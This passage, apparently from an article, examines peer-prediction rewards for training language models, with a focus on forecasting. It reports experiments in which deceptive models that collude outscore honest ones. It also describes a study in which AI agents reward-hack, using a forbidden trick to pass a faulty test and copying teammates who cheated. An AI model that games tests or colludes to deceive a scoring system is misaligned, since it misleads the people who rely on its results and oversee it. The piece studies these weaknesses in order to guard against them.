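| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% |
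| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% |

The largest Qwen model did best and the next largest did worst. Each of these tests had only two participants, who would have tied under an ideal expert, so the first theorem can't explain why honest answers scored higher. The advantage must come from something else, such as inconsistencies in a real expert's probabilities, and it might not last through training or a change of expert. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, but this means the method still needs some answers that can be checked.

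### When half the group lies

Both theorems concern whether a single participant gains by lying while the rest are honest. Qiu and colleagues say that the theorems do not cover collusion, and they ran some initial tests of it. With four Llama participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, a lone deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive models scored higher.

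The much smaller SmolLM-360M was more resistant to deception. Honest participants still received higher rewards than deceptive ones when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers also calculated what reward each participant would have received by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. By this measure, honesty brought higher rewards overall, even with three deceivers.

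The second comparison is the relevant one for a model deciding alone, but a training run that ranks answers from different participants uses the first. On the groups that Mistral scored, such a run would have taught the model to deceive. The deceivers in these tests also hadn't coordinated, though each had the same instruction to be false and convincing. If they had agreed on one false answer and one argument for it, their answers would have been easier for the expert to predict.

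### From physics to judgment

The score works much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy, subject by subject:

| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

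Deceptive answers were also easier to detect in STEM. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less there, so the second theorem requires fewer models. It may also help that correct solutions to a physics problem share many steps, while wrong ones make errors at different steps. In general knowledge, answers may well share a popular misconception.

Forecasting whether a government will fall, or the risk of extinction by 2100, is more like writing a humanities essay than solving a physics problem, because forecasters start from different priors and weigh evidence that is only loosely related to the answer. The correlation for such questions is unknown, but 0.66 would be an optimistic guess. Training would reward a style of writing if the correlation were near zero, and worse forecasts if it were negative.

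Long answers make this more likely, because the score is summed over every word. Suppose two forecasters each write 400 words and base their arguments on the same well-known report. If the source's answer makes each word of the target's answer 1 percent more probable, the source earns about 4.0. Raising the probability of the target's final figure from 5 to 50 percent adds only 2.3. The shared report is therefore a low-effort signal, like the length of an essay, and two forecasters who quote it could outscore two who reach the same figure by separate routes.

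### Discounting what everybody has read

An earlier method, from *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), deals with part of this problem. It is meant to reward people for thorough reviews of scientific papers. In its first version, a language model reads one review and predicts another review of the same paper, and the first reviewer earns the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the second review. A reviewer who has only skimmed the abstract can score fairly well, because the other review will probably mention the same topics.

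The second version therefore also shows the model the abstract. A review that only repeats the abstract then doesn't improve the model's prediction of the other review, but one that points out a flaw in the proof still does if the other reviewer noticed it too. Lu and colleagues also have a model summarise and reword the reviews first, so that reviewers aren't rewarded for writing in a similar style.

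They tested both versions on reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the expected score, and a review by the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The drop was larger when the model had seen the abstract. The test used models available in 2024. The other review was always written by a human, so the test doesn't show what happens when models write both.

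An organiser of a forecasting tournament could do the same by showing the expert the background material and all the well-known published estimates. Forecasters would then earn a reward only for what they added. Subtracting a baseline, as Qiu and colleagues do, would also be wise, because under the formula of Lu and colleagues, a group that only repeated the abstract would be very predictable and could outscore careful reviewers. Neither step corrects for low-effort signals that the organiser hasn't thought of, or for misconceptions that forecasters didn't get from any particular source.

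### Judges paid by a determinant

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, avoid written answers as the thing to predict. One model answers questions, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether each answer is correct. The organiser splits the questions into two halves and, for each half and each pair of judges, calculates

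(both say "correct" × both say "incorrect") − (only the first says "correct" × only the second says "correct").

The answers are split into two halves, and each half gives a two-by-two table of two judges' verdicts. A judge's payment is the product of the two tables' determinants, added up over the other judges. If two judges agree that two answers in each half are correct and two are incorrect, each determinant is 4 and the pair adds 16 to each judge's payment. A judge who calls everything correct always earns zero. As with mutual information, garbling a verdict can't raise the expected payment.

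Over ten rounds, the rewards adjust a separate set of probabilities for each judge's verdicts, leaving the models' parameters unchanged. On MMLU, a majority of the judges then chose the right answer 71 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the best alternative method. The two weaker judges improved most, from 42 and 46 percent to 69, while the strongest improved from 63 to 68. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority was right only 23 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

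Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' verdicts are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the judges process their inputs separately. But models run separately can still make correlated mistakes, as Kohli showed with nine judges. The proof that learning converges to honesty also assumes that the judges start close to honest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the method only on factual questions.

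### Peers who can see each other

All these scores assume that the source can't see the target's answer. A source that sees the answer can predict it almost perfectly by copying it.

Some systems deliberately let models read each other's work. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference, and a log ratio like that of Qiu and colleagues measures how much each earlier answer helps to predict it. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average. But the method trains each earlier model on its own answer and gives the least predictive answers the most weight, so the gains are not evidence that rewarding predictive answers works.

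AI agents can also pick up cheating from their peers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by a trick that their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent used the trick. Of those who saw in a shared record that a teammate had used it and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent used it too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every solution that used the trick, 59 of the 172 agents who saw such a solution still cheated.

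These agents had fixed parameters and earned no peer score, so they were copying what they saw, not responding to a reward. A peer score would also reward the copying, because agents who copy one another are easy to predict. The acceptance in the record also came from an automated check that was wrong, much as a peer score would be if it rewarded a shared mistake.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one honest agent had warned the team and 2 after a second warning. Vaid studied only programming and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we do not know how readily forecasts would spread this way. An organiser can avoid the risk with little effort by collecting all the answers before any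 model sees another's answer or score.

### The missing forecasting test

No published experiment appears to have trained a forecasting model on peer scores and then checked it on resolved questions. The nearest is an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026), which trained small Qwen models on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions and rewarded them for matching the current market price. Traders profit only if their predictions are right, so the price is more like the panel of superforecasters in the 2021 accuracy experiment than a group of peers whose answers are not tied to outcomes.

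The training brought the models' forecasts much closer to market prices. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a logarithmic score that compares forecasts with the market price (higher is better). The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. But Levy measured success by the same prices used to compute the reward, so the result doesn't show whether the models got better at predicting events.

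Levy chose prices because single outcomes are noisy. When a die lands on six, a model that correctly gave that result a one-in-six chance scores worse than one that was wrongly certain of it. To test the effect of this noise, Levy trained a model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. With the true answers as the target, it got about 75 percent right. In another version, each answer served as the percentage chance of a simulated event, and the model was trained only on whether the event happened. It got about 65 percent right, slightly less than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

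Training on real outcomes also failed in the thesis, where the models ended up answering 50 percent to everything. The problem seems to have been scale and method rather than outcomes themselves. Turtel and colleagues improved a far larger model with outcome rewards, and Levy has since said that a choice in the training method weakened the thesis's outcome-based results. Long training on outcome rewards can also push forecasts towards 0 or 100 percent, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* says that training on prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but adds bias, because prices give frequent feedback but can carry traders' herding and mistakes. Scores from other models would probably reduce variance and add bias even more, since they give more feedback still and no money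 is at stake to correct the bias.

Researchers could test this method properly without waiting decades. They could take questions that resolved after a model's training data ends, train one copy on peer scores alone and another on outcomes, and compare both with the original model on questions that none of them had seen. They should include questions on which the models start out sharing a mistake, to show whether the peer score corrects the mistake or reinforces it.
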